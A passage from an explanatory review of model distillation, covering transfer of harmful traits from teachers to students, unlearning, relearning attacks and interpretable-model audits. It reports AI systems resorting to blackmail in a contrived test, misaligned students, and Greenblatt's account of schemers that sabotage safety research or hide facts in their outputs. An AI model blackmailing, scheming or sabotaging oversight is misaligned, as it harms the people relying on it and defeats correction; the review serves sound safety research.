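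Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly, and trained students from other model families on the answers. The students got better at such questions, and their decisions moved towards those of their teachers, an effect Tang and Yen call imprinting. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite model, the figures were 52% and 28%.

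Traces tied to shared weights are an unlikely explanation for these differences, which are too large to fit easily with the small cross-model effects that Tang and colleagues found for numbers. The Qwen2.5 student comes from the same developer as its teacher, but Granite does not. A very broad persona doesn't explain the differences well either, because the students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite then hardly changed.

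A few word choices carried part of the signal. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have written different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather" or "outcome". Excluding these positions from the loss reduced the gap between Granite's two students from 23 points to 10, and between Qwen2.5's from 28 to 20. Excluding the same number of random positions had little effect. A human reader would probably see nothing about harm in these words, but models from several families responded to them.

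### Gemini's inherited traits

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from its interpretability team, examines traits that arose in a real product, Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. Filtering the fine-tuning data had worked surprisingly badly, so the team looked for the source of each trait.

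Researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned and trained it on replies to 10,000 prompts collected for Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, the student acquired its confusion about the date and its tendency to blackmail. The student did not acquire these traits when other companies' models replied to the same prompts. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the replies.

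The team then applied both treatments to selected prompts. For date confusion, they chose 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where a reply involved role play. Replacing Gemini's replies with Olmo's data on those prompts alone removed each trait, but deleting them had almost no effect.

That result is evidence against missed content as the explanation, at least for the examples the team had picked out. The contribution of the remaining replies is less clear. Google DeepMind regards the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues weaken that inference a little by showing that some transfer is possible without shared starting weights. A single "Gemini persona" is also an unlikely explanation, because the three traits behaved differently. A student might still learn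 several narrower tendencies from style. For example, the team suggests that Gemini's readiness to role-play led to the blackmail.

A later replication used openly available teacher and student models from different families, which makes it less likely that the trait passed through traces tied to shared weights. Google's Gemma 4 taught Nemotron, an Nvidia model, and the student's rate of blackmail rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's answers cut it to 9%. No blackmail transferred when the student was an untuned Qwen model.

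The replication also tested one version of the persona explanation. An untuned Qwen model that had learned from an older Gemma model expressed more distress, perhaps because it had come to identify as Gemma and already associated Gemma with distress. When every reply that mentioned Gemma or Google was removed, the student no longer identified as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. The student may still have inferred an unnamed persona from the style of the replies.

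### Misalignment with and without the teacher's text

Askin and colleagues compared on-policy distillation, in which the student never trains on anything the teacher wrote, with two off-policy methods: fine-tuning on the teacher's text and matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text. They made each teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful replies in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started from the same well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts. For the off-policy methods, they also filtered out any misaligned replies. The table shows how often Llama students then gave coherent but misaligned replies to questions about medicine and sport.

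| Method | After harmless general prompts | After mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time. With general prompts, training on the teacher's scores alone transferred more misalignment than fine-tuning on its text. Training on mathematics problems transferred much less, even though there were six times as many of them as general prompts.

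Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy training only reinforced the few bad replies that the student already wrote. They removed misaligned replies before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the student's text. The student still became just as misaligned, so the teacher's scores on harmless text must have passed on the trait.

In another experiment, one model wrote the text and a different model supervised the student on it. One Qwen teacher was misaligned in medical tutoring and another in summarising sports articles. When the medical teacher supervised a student on text from the sports model, 76% of the student's replies to requests for medical advice were misaligned. When the sports teacher supervised a student on text from the medical model, 21% were. The pattern of misalignment depended mainly on which teacher supplied the probabilities, and hardly on which model wrote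 the text.

Because teacher and student always shared a starting model, these experiments can't show whether traits need shared weights to pass between them. Tang and Yen's on-policy test suggests they don't, at least for milder traits. Their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers scored text written by Qwen2.5 and Granite, and the resulting students differed by 7 and 9 points in how often they avoided harm.

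### Filtering, rewriting and other remedies

Filtering for visible content has the weakest record of the proposed remedies. It failed with numbers, faithful paraphrases, Gemini's replies and text the student wrote itself. A stricter filter may not help much. In the open replication, several combined passes of a distress filter removed twice as many replies as one pass, but the student's average distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. In another test, a Qwen model that denied documented facts about Chinese politics taught a small Llama model. The researcher removed the only four of the 20,000 replies that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, but the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training.

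Gisler and colleagues' dolphin experiment showed that paraphrasing can't remove a trait if the biased teacher does it. Tang and Yen had other models do the paraphrasing. Before it, Granite's two students differed by 23 points in how often they avoided harm. The gap was 22 points after Qwen2.5 paraphrased the answers, 15 after a Mistral model did, and 7 after Granite itself did. Paraphrasing sometimes helped, but it never removed the difference, and it could add a shift of its own. After Qwen2.5's paraphrasing, about two thirds of the telltale words Tang and Yen checked still marked points where the two teachers would have chosen differently.

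Choosing a student from a different model family is a good defence against signals hidden in lists of numbers, but it protects much less when the data is ordinary prose, which developers mostly use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites evidence that traits can pass between models when the prompts cover many subjects.

Changing how the student trains has had limited success in preventing unintended traits from passing to it. Kitkana and Arora tried a published method that holds the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then relaxes the constraint. Their digit student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the method. Removing the harmful component of each update prevented the transfer completely, but only because they already knew the trait and could measure it.

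Safety training after distillation didn't erase the teacher's influence. Tang and Yen trained students to prefer the safer of two replies, which made all of them avoid harm more often. But the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39% of cases, compared with 52% for the student of the original teacher.

Having a better-behaved teacher answer selected prompts has worked best so far. Besides the results for Gemini and Nemotron, it worked for the Llama model that denied facts about China. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers cut its rate of denial to about 5%. But it is hard to know which prompts to choose. People might not connect role play with blackmail, and Google DeepMind found that using Gemini's replies to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, under 1% of the data, also increased blackmail.

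A developer can also test the teacher for unwanted traits before distilling it, but the teacher's score only imperfectly predicts how strongly the student will show them. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained with the statement at the end passed on much more of the preference.

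## Can distillation make a model deliberately less capable and safer?

Earlier sections described abilities that students lose by accident. Developers can also remove an ability on purpose because it seems dangerous. Nobody knows exactly which of a network's weights produce the ability, so developers can rarely delete it directly. They can instead answer some requests with a weaker model, train the strong model to stop showing the ability, or distil the wanted abilities into a student that never acquires the rest.

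| Form of downgrading | Where the unwanted ability ends up | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a weaker model | In the strong model, behind a filter | Worse answers, some of them to harmless requests | Someone gets past the filter or steals the weights |
| Suppression by fine-tuning | Hidden in the model's weights | Some damage to related abilities | A little more training brings it back |
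| Distilling only the wanted abilities | Mostly absent from the student | A long training run | The teacher's outputs reveal the ability, or the student loses too much |

### Switching to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's help page, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When a request concerns something like building malware, a less capable Opus model answers that request instead, and the user can see the switch. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer.

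Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests, about 99% of the requests it flags will be harmless. Anthropic seems to have had this problem in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

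Users may also object to a downgrade they can't see. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic covertly limited its usefulness for AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that the company dropped the policy within about a day, after a backlash from researchers and developers.

Since the strong model keeps all its abilities, the protection depends entirely on how well the classifier works. It doesn't help if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the classifier.

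### Suppressing an ability by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a stolen or published copy is also less capable. Lee and colleagues tested three unlearning methods. Each uses a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted ability and a "retain set" of examples of what the model should keep.

- Gradient difference minimises $L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set while staying good at the retain set.
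- Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations. For inputs from the forget set, it pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction.

These methods can look very effective. One small model solved 88% of additions and subtractions and 87% of multiplications and divisions. Maximum entropy cut the multiplication and division score to about 1% and left the addition and subtraction score at 80%. RMU was less effective, leaving multiplication and division at 7% and reducing addition and subtraction to 62%.

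But the lost ability returns quickly if someone fine-tunes the model to recover it, which is called a relearning attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed.

Asking a model to act ignorant is weaker still. In *DUET* (2026), an instruction placed before the conversation cut a model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 40.0 to 4.5, but an adversarial prompt raised it back to 37.6. A student distilled from the instructed model kept its low score under the same attack because it had no instruction to override. The attack changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show how the student would respond to further training.

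### Models that know only what their task requires

In his 2023 research agenda, Stephen Casper argued for scoping AI systems used where mistakes are serious. He distinguished passive scoping, in which the developer lists what to keep and lets the model forget everything else, from active scoping, in which the developer lists what to remove. The furniture shop could use passive scoping to get a chatbot that handles deliveries and refunds. The maker of a general assistant might use active scoping to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

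The strongest reason for passive scoping is that developers can't test for failures they haven't thought of. They can, however, write a complete list of the tasks a model needs to do without predicting what might go wrong. If the shop's chatbot knows no chemistry, users can't get chemistry out of it, even with a trick nobody foresaw. Casper thought fine-tuning was poorly suited to passive scoping, citing evidence that it changes behaviour superficially and hardly alters the underlying mechanisms. He listed distillation and training on carefully selected data among the alternatives.

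He also set a demanding standard for success. A model scoped to exclude bioterrorism should fail at it even when asked in an uncommon language, jailbroken, fine-tuned on a little related data, or given relevant research papers in its prompt. It should still pass a school biology exam, a condition that is much easier to meet for a furniture shop's model than for a general assistant, which has to handle most of biology.

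Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A chatbot without knowledge of fraud can't warn a customer about a fake refund notice, and it may be easier to deceive. Scoping is therefore better suited to removing knowledge of how to cause harm than knowledge of how to recognize it, though the two often overlap.

### Drexler's compact learner

Drexler proposed a much more radical separation of ability from knowledge. His 2015 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute assumes a deliberately difficult situation:

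1. AI systems can make better AI systems, which can in turn do the same.
2. Nobody can tell what these systems contain or how they work.
3. Commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use them.
4. Nobody has a full solution to the dangers of superintelligent agents.

He also assumes that AI systems can improve other AI systems before becoming dangerous agents, or that developers can return to a saved early version and make that happen. Otherwise, the system making the improvements might already be working against its developers.

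The first step is to have such a system write the smallest program that can still learn. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. In symbols, the task is roughly

$$\min_S \; \ell(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(S, c) \ge p \;\text{ for every test curriculum } c$$

where $\ell(S)$ is the length of the new system's description, $P(S,c)$ is how well it performs after studying curriculum $c$, and $p$ is the required standard. Unlike ordinary distillation, this doesn't ask the new system to reproduce the old one's outputs. It only has to be able to learn.

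Drexler expects most factual knowledge to disappear because it takes up space and can be taught again later. Infants, for example, are born with no vocabulary and still learn whichever language they hear. No system, however intelligent, could guess the words of English or Chinese from first principles, and the same is true of most of history and biology. Mathematics and logic would probably survive, since a good learner needs them or can work them out.

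Developers then control what each copy of the learner studies, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might learn only aerodynamics and another only circuit design. A second round of distillation could remove a specialist's ability to learn anything more. Developers could also return the specialist to a saved state after each job so it wouldn't accumulate information about its users. For larger projects, they would connect several specialists. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist talks to the customer, others propose designs, and others test them in simulation.

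One objection is that an AI system with harmful plans might hide them inside structures it needs for learning. Drexler replies that a specific plan for acting in the world has to contain a lot of information about that world, which a general learner doesn't need. The distillation process could also build a new, compact structure that does the same job and discard the old one, so nobody would have to find the plan or understand what the old structure contained.

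Compression is better at removing harmful plans than harmful goals. A plan to take over a particular data centre has to include details of its layout and security, but a tendency to seek control might take very few bits to describe, and a capable learner could form new plans later. The result also depends on the system that does the compressing. If that system was trying to preserve a harmful goal, it could write the goal into the new program, and the description might be only slightly longer than the true minimum, which nobody knows. Drexler proposes restarting from an earlier, unproblematic version, which requires having one.

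He also acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a capable system could infer from ordinary facts about the world, and that safe specialists could combine into an unsafe whole. Much of modern language models' ability to learn from a few examples seems to come from training on vast amounts of text. If so, removing the knowledge they gained from that text could also remove this ability.

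### Why a suppressed skill comes back

Lee and colleagues tested a more modest separation with existing methods. They asked whether unlearning fails because the model imitates ignorance badly or because even perfect imitation isn't enough.

They trained small language models from scratch in two settings. In one, a model with 100 million parameters learned English and Korean, and Korean was the unwanted ability. In the other, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four arithmetic operations, and multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities. For each setting, they also trained a model, which they call an oracle, on data without the unwanted material.

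They then distilled each oracle into two students, one that started as the full model, which had the unwanted ability, and one that started from random weights. Both students matched the oracle very closely on wanted and unwanted material. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result. The student that started as the full model relearned the unwanted ability much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed.

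A simplified network shows how two models with the same outputs can differ like this. Suppose its output on multiplication problems is

$$f(x) = r(x) + g\,m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ comes from layers that can multiply, $g$ is one weight connecting those layers to the output, and $r(x)$ is everything else. The easiest way to imitate a model that can't multiply is to set $g$ to zero. Once $g$ is zero, changing a weight $w$ inside the multiplying layers has no effect on the output:

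$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = g\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w} = 0$$

Reducing the training loss then doesn't require changing those layers, and an attacker only needs to raise $g$ again to reconnect them. A student that starts from random weights has no working layers that multiply, so an attacker has to build them. Real networks don't have a single switch like $g$, but suppressed abilities may survive in them in a similar way.

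Distilling an oracle has no practical use, since a developer who had one could just release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used a teacher that had gone through one of the three unlearning methods, and distilled it into a randomly initialized network. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained on clean data. The distillation text still included Korean and multiplication, but the teacher's outputs on that text contained little that would help the student learn either.

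The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had kept some of its skill at multiplication, and its student relearned faster than the students of the other two teachers, though still more slowly than the RMU teacher itself.

### UNDO and its costs

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something between that and fine-tuning. Their method, UNDO (short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs"), has three steps:

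1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all of the copy's weights. The result is the student.
3. Distil the teacher into the student until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damaged weights are

$$\theta_S = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\beta N$$

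where $\theta_T$ are the teacher's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. The first term shrinks the old weights, and this matters more than the noise. Setting $\beta$ to zero, which adds no noise at all, can also work.

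More damage made students more resistant to relearning but slower to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with training time, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be about 0.55 or more. This threshold resembles a result from Stanton and colleagues' experiment with mixed starting weights, in which students that kept enough of the teacher's weights returned to the teacher's solution. Perhaps training a lightly damaged student likewise restores its old mechanisms, including the hidden ones.

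At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For a large developer, needing fewer labels could matter more than using less compute.

Distillation may save less compute than it seems to, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A teacher of the student's size adds about a third to the compute for each step, by the formula given earlier. If the batches are equally large, 60% to 80% of the steps means 80% to 107% of the operations. A developer who was going to distil the model anyway needs much less extra compute, since only the unlearning is new.

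UNDO worked less well on a more realistic problem. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made both maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.9 points on average, and other methods balanced safety and performance about as well.

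They couldn't fix this by increasing the damage, because the student didn't recover:

| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so 25% is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models in their study needed 20% to 35% of their original training data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford to train on that much, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work. Hazardous biology is also harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English.

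Other methods have also made removed knowledge harder to relearn. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove knowledge from a model that handles both images and text. Retraining the model on 20% of the forgotten material raised its accuracy on that material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets minor components of a model's internal representations. Models treated this way recovered less of the WMDP material than models with the same accuracy before the attack. Distillation is therefore not the only approach, but these results don't compare the two approaches with equal resources.

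### Knowledge that leaks through

A developer might hope to skip unlearning and leave dangerous subjects out of $D$. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would use this approach to make the model mentioned earlier, which knows very little about AI. Removing AI from the original training data might cost too much, perhaps because a model learns to act as an effective agent faster if it understands what it is. Once a capable model exists, developers can have it write new training data that avoids AI.

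The student might still infer what the data leaves out. Suppose the furniture shop buys oak from Poland and, confidentially, from Latvia. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions Latvia, but keeps "The shop buys its oak from Poland." When predicting the last word, the teacher gives "Poland" a probability of 60% and "Latvia" 35%. A student trained to match those probabilities can learn about the confidential supplier from a sentence that doesn't mention it.

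Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed a more surprising leak. They gave points on a plane random labels from three classes and trained a teacher to memorise them. Students then trained on 60% of the points. Those given the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, which is no better than chance, while those given the teacher's soft targets got about 50% right, even though the labels had no pattern to infer.

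In a second experiment, the teacher learned a form of addition in which sums wrap around after 112, as hours do after 12. The teacher trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. One teacher had memorised its sums without finding the general rule. Its students, when trained on enough of the same sums at a temperature of 10, also got all the other sums it had memorised right. They did as badly as the teacher on sums it had never seen. At a temperature of 0.1, where a soft target is almost the same as a single answer, the student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had.

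These networks are small, and the students saw a large share of what the teacher had memorised. Still, a developer who wants to withhold knowledge should probably train on filtered text rather than on full probabilities, even though full probabilities preserve performance better. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also reports that students gained a teacher's knowledge of a domain they had never seen, but only when the distillation set included outside data as well as the original data. They lost some of that knowledge when they later learned from another teacher.

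Greenblatt raises several of these problems himself. The student might learn reasoning the teacher didn't write down, and a teacher with hidden aims might deliberately encode facts in its text. A capable student could also work out some of the missing knowledge, though it would be less practised at using it. Because developers can't predict all the knowledge a model will need, they will be tempted to add more back.

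He also suggests combining this kind of control with false information. If most of what a student knows comes from text the developer generated, true and false statements can look alike. A very capable model might recognize a falsehood, but it could still be uncertain about things like which safety measures its developer uses.

### Repeated self-distillation

If one round of distillation leaves some unwanted behaviour in place, more rounds might seem likely to remove it gradually. The developer would distil the model into a new network of the same kind, distil that network into another, and so on. Each network would pass on only the behaviour that the distillation data requires.

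Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett analysed this process mathematically in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). Their models fit a curve to data while paying a penalty for complexity, and each new model learns from the previous one's predictions. In a simplified version with a fixed penalty $c$, we can split the training targets into separate patterns. Each fit multiplies pattern $j$ by

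$$\frac{d_j}{d_j + c}$$

where $d_j$ measures how easily this type of model can represent the pattern on the training inputs. After $t$ fits, the pattern has shrunk by this factor to the power $t$. With $c = 1$:

| | After 1 fit | After 5 fits | After 20 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern ($d = 9$) | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| Hard pattern ($d = 1$) | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

Repeated self-distillation removes the patterns that are hard to represent, whether or not they are useful. In the early rounds these may be mostly noise, so the model improves, but later rounds remove useful patterns as well. Mobahi and colleagues found experimentally that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, while further rounds can make the model worse.

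This makes it a poor tool for safety. A dangerous ability could be easy to represent because it shares most of its structure with a useful one, as writing malware does with ordinary programming. A rare but important behaviour, such as responding properly to a report of an injury, might be lost early. The theory does show that making a model simpler is different from making it safer, but it covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model, so it can't predict which behaviours a language model would lose first.

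The shrinkage also comes entirely from the penalty. If $c = 0$, the factor is 1 and repetition changes nothing on the training inputs.

### Leaving misalignment behind

Greenblatt also considers using distillation to remove misalignment while keeping nearly all of a model's abilities. He imagines a model that could do much of the work inside an AI company but may be a schemer, meaning it pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. The developers take a weaker model they trust and train it to imitate the strong model's work. The weaker model would often be the base model that the strong model was trained from, before reinforcement learning.

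Distillation might make a model safer mainly because developers can choose the distillation data much more freely than the original training data. To make the strong model capable, they had to train it on whatever tasks worked best. Some of those tasks may have taught it reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly, and this may have led to scheming. Once the model is capable, the developers can collect examples of its abilities on almost any tasks. They could fine-tune it to behave honestly on one set of tasks, record its work there, and remove any remaining reward hacks before training the student.

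Filtering should also work better during distillation than during reinforcement learning, because the recorded examples in a distillation set don't adapt to the filter. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to get around whatever filter the developers use, and if most attempts contain some cheating, discarding all of those attempts would leave too little to learn from.

Greenblatt describes three ways in which the student could acquire the abilities and still end up misaligned:

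- The data may contain bad behaviour that is too subtle for the filters. For instance, if the student has to learn safety research, the teacher could include research that it had quietly sabotaged.
- The teacher's ordinary work may reveal so much about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure, misalignment included, without seeing a single bad example.
- The cause of the misalignment may still be present. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, changing the data won't help, and Greenblatt calls this case "basically hopeless".

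The experiments in the previous section make the second failure more plausible, since students there acquired traits from correct or harmless answers. The experiments also support choosing the data carefully, since Askin and colleagues' teachers passed on much less misalignment through mathematics problems than through general prompts. But researchers had given those teachers a narrow fault, and a schemer that knew about the distillation might choose its examples more carefully.

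More speculatively, a student that imitates a schemer may not become one itself. It might instead act as though it were guessing which of many possible schemers to imitate, some of which would have worse plans than the original and be easier to catch. Developers could also label the strong model's work as coming from a possibly misaligned AI, and work by weaker, trusted models as coming from an aligned one. They would then ask the student to act as the aligned AI and use a little reinforcement learning to raise its performance. Greenblatt warns that the reinforcement learning could bring the scheming back, because the student would already know how to imitate a more capable schemer.

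Greenblatt rates distillation techniques as mildly to moderately promising, partly because they take little compute. Copying what a model learned from reinforcement learning back into its base model takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did, so developers could try many versions. The reduction is less certain for abilities that come from pretraining. He doesn't know whether distillation could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute. Trying many versions would help only if developers could tell whether a student was less misaligned than its teacher.

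## Can a transparent student reveal how an opaque model decides?

An auditor who can't read a teacher can distil it into a transparent student, such as a small decision tree, a short list of rules, or an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the input. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a large neural network, and a tree with ten questions matches the network's result for nearly every applicant. Anyone can read the tree and see that it checks postcode before income. But the tree copies only the network's outputs, so the network itself may ignore postcodes. Researchers disagree about how much such a tree reveals about the network.

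### Decision trees

An ordinary algorithm for growing decision trees splits its training examples at every question, so the questions near the bottom depend on very few examples. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem by querying the teacher. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network's answers.
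2. Pick the leaf of the tree where another question could raise fidelity the most.
3. Invent new inputs that would reach that leaf and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's answers. It may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. Repeat until the tree has 15 questions, or until nearly all the inputs at each leaf get the same answer.

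Step 2 scores each leaf $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the share of inputs that end up there. A leaf with 20% of inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.02, while one with 5% of inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN would work on the second leaf first.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree trained on labels | TREPAN tree | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
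|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (gene switches in DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were smaller and more accurate than the trees trained on labels. For protein-coding DNA, they had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for the trees trained on labels. The promoter tree was only three percentage points less accurate than its network but gave a different answer from it on one input in seven, so the tree is a less reliable guide to the network than its accuracy suggests.

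TREPAN generates inputs by setting each feature's value separately, so some inputs may combine values that never occur together in real patients. The tree may then use some of its 15 questions to match the network on these unrealistic cases.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree that ordinary gradient training can fit. Each question is a weighted sum of the whole input, and the probability of taking the right-hand branch at question $i$ is

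$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities over the answers, and the tree's output comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

On handwritten digits, a decision tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on labels, and 96.76% when trained on targets that combined the labels with a neural network's predictions. This closed about half the gap to the network's 99.21%. Distillation closed much less of the gap when the task was to recognise capital letters from numerical measurements, raising the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with the network's 95.9%.

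These trees are only partly readable. Eight questions lead to each answer, but each question involves a weight for every pixel, so Frosst and Hinton displayed the weights as pictures. In one small tree, a question separates 3s from 8s by testing for the strokes that would close the open side of a 3. In a tree that predicts the winner of the board game Connect Four, the first question separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

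Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, and they point out that it works "in a completely different way". This difference matters to an auditor who wants to know how the network makes its decisions, but not to someone who will make decisions with the tree, since they can read the model they are using.

A simple model can sometimes replace a complex one with very little loss of accuracy. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes an ensemble of 500 trees, containing 32,000 rules in total, that explained 55% of the variation in the outcome it predicted. Ten of those rules, some shortened, explained 50% of the variation.

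### Distill-and-Compare

A readable copy shows how a score varies with each feature, but not whether it should vary that way. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues therefore trained two transparent models on data about the same people. The mimic model copies the score, while the outcome model predicts what actually happened, such as whether each borrower defaulted. The auditor then looks for features that the two models treat differently.

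The method needs only a table of people with their features, scores and outcomes. The auditor doesn't have to query the scoring model, which companies rarely allow. The mimic model $\hat S$ minimises the average squared error on the scores,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(S(x_t)-\hat S(x_t)\big)^2$$

and the outcome model learns from the real outcomes with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. Both have the form

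$$a + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $a$ is a constant. Each $g_i$ is a curve that shows how much one feature adds to the predicted risk, and each $g_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The curves can take almost any shape, so the model is much more flexible than a weighted sum.

Tan and colleagues chose additive models because an auditor can compare two of them by subtracting one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If being 19 adds 0.5 to the risk in the outcome model but subtracts 0.3 in the mimic model, the score puts 19-year-olds' risk 0.8 lower than their outcomes suggest. The researchers also computed a confidence interval for each difference so that they wouldn't mistake noise for a finding. Decision trees are harder to compare because two trees may test different features in a different order, and there is no obvious way to subtract one from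 the other.

The comparison makes sense only if both models use the same scale. One score, from the Chicago police, hardly varied with real risk below 350 and then rose steeply. Tan and colleagues corrected such scores before training so that equal steps in the score meant equal steps in risk.

They tested the method on two scores whose construction was at least partly known. The first was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers scored 126,457 police stops with it and trained a mimic model on all 40 recorded features. The mimic recovered the three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

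The second was the Chicago score, which estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. The mimic model, trained on all 16, gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex. The unused features were informative in the outcome model, so a lack of useful information doesn't fully explain why they got almost no weight in the mimic model.

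These tests favour the transparent student because an additive model can represent the New York formula, a weighted sum, exactly, and because the data for both scores included every feature the scores were known to use.

### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret. Tan and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS scores and later criminal records of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, which journalists at ProPublica had obtained.

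| Feature | Risk in the mimic model compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of earlier offences | About the same |
| Age 20 to 70 | About the same |
| Age 18 or 19 | Much lower |
| Race | Higher for African Americans, lower for white people |
| Gender | Higher for women, lower for men |

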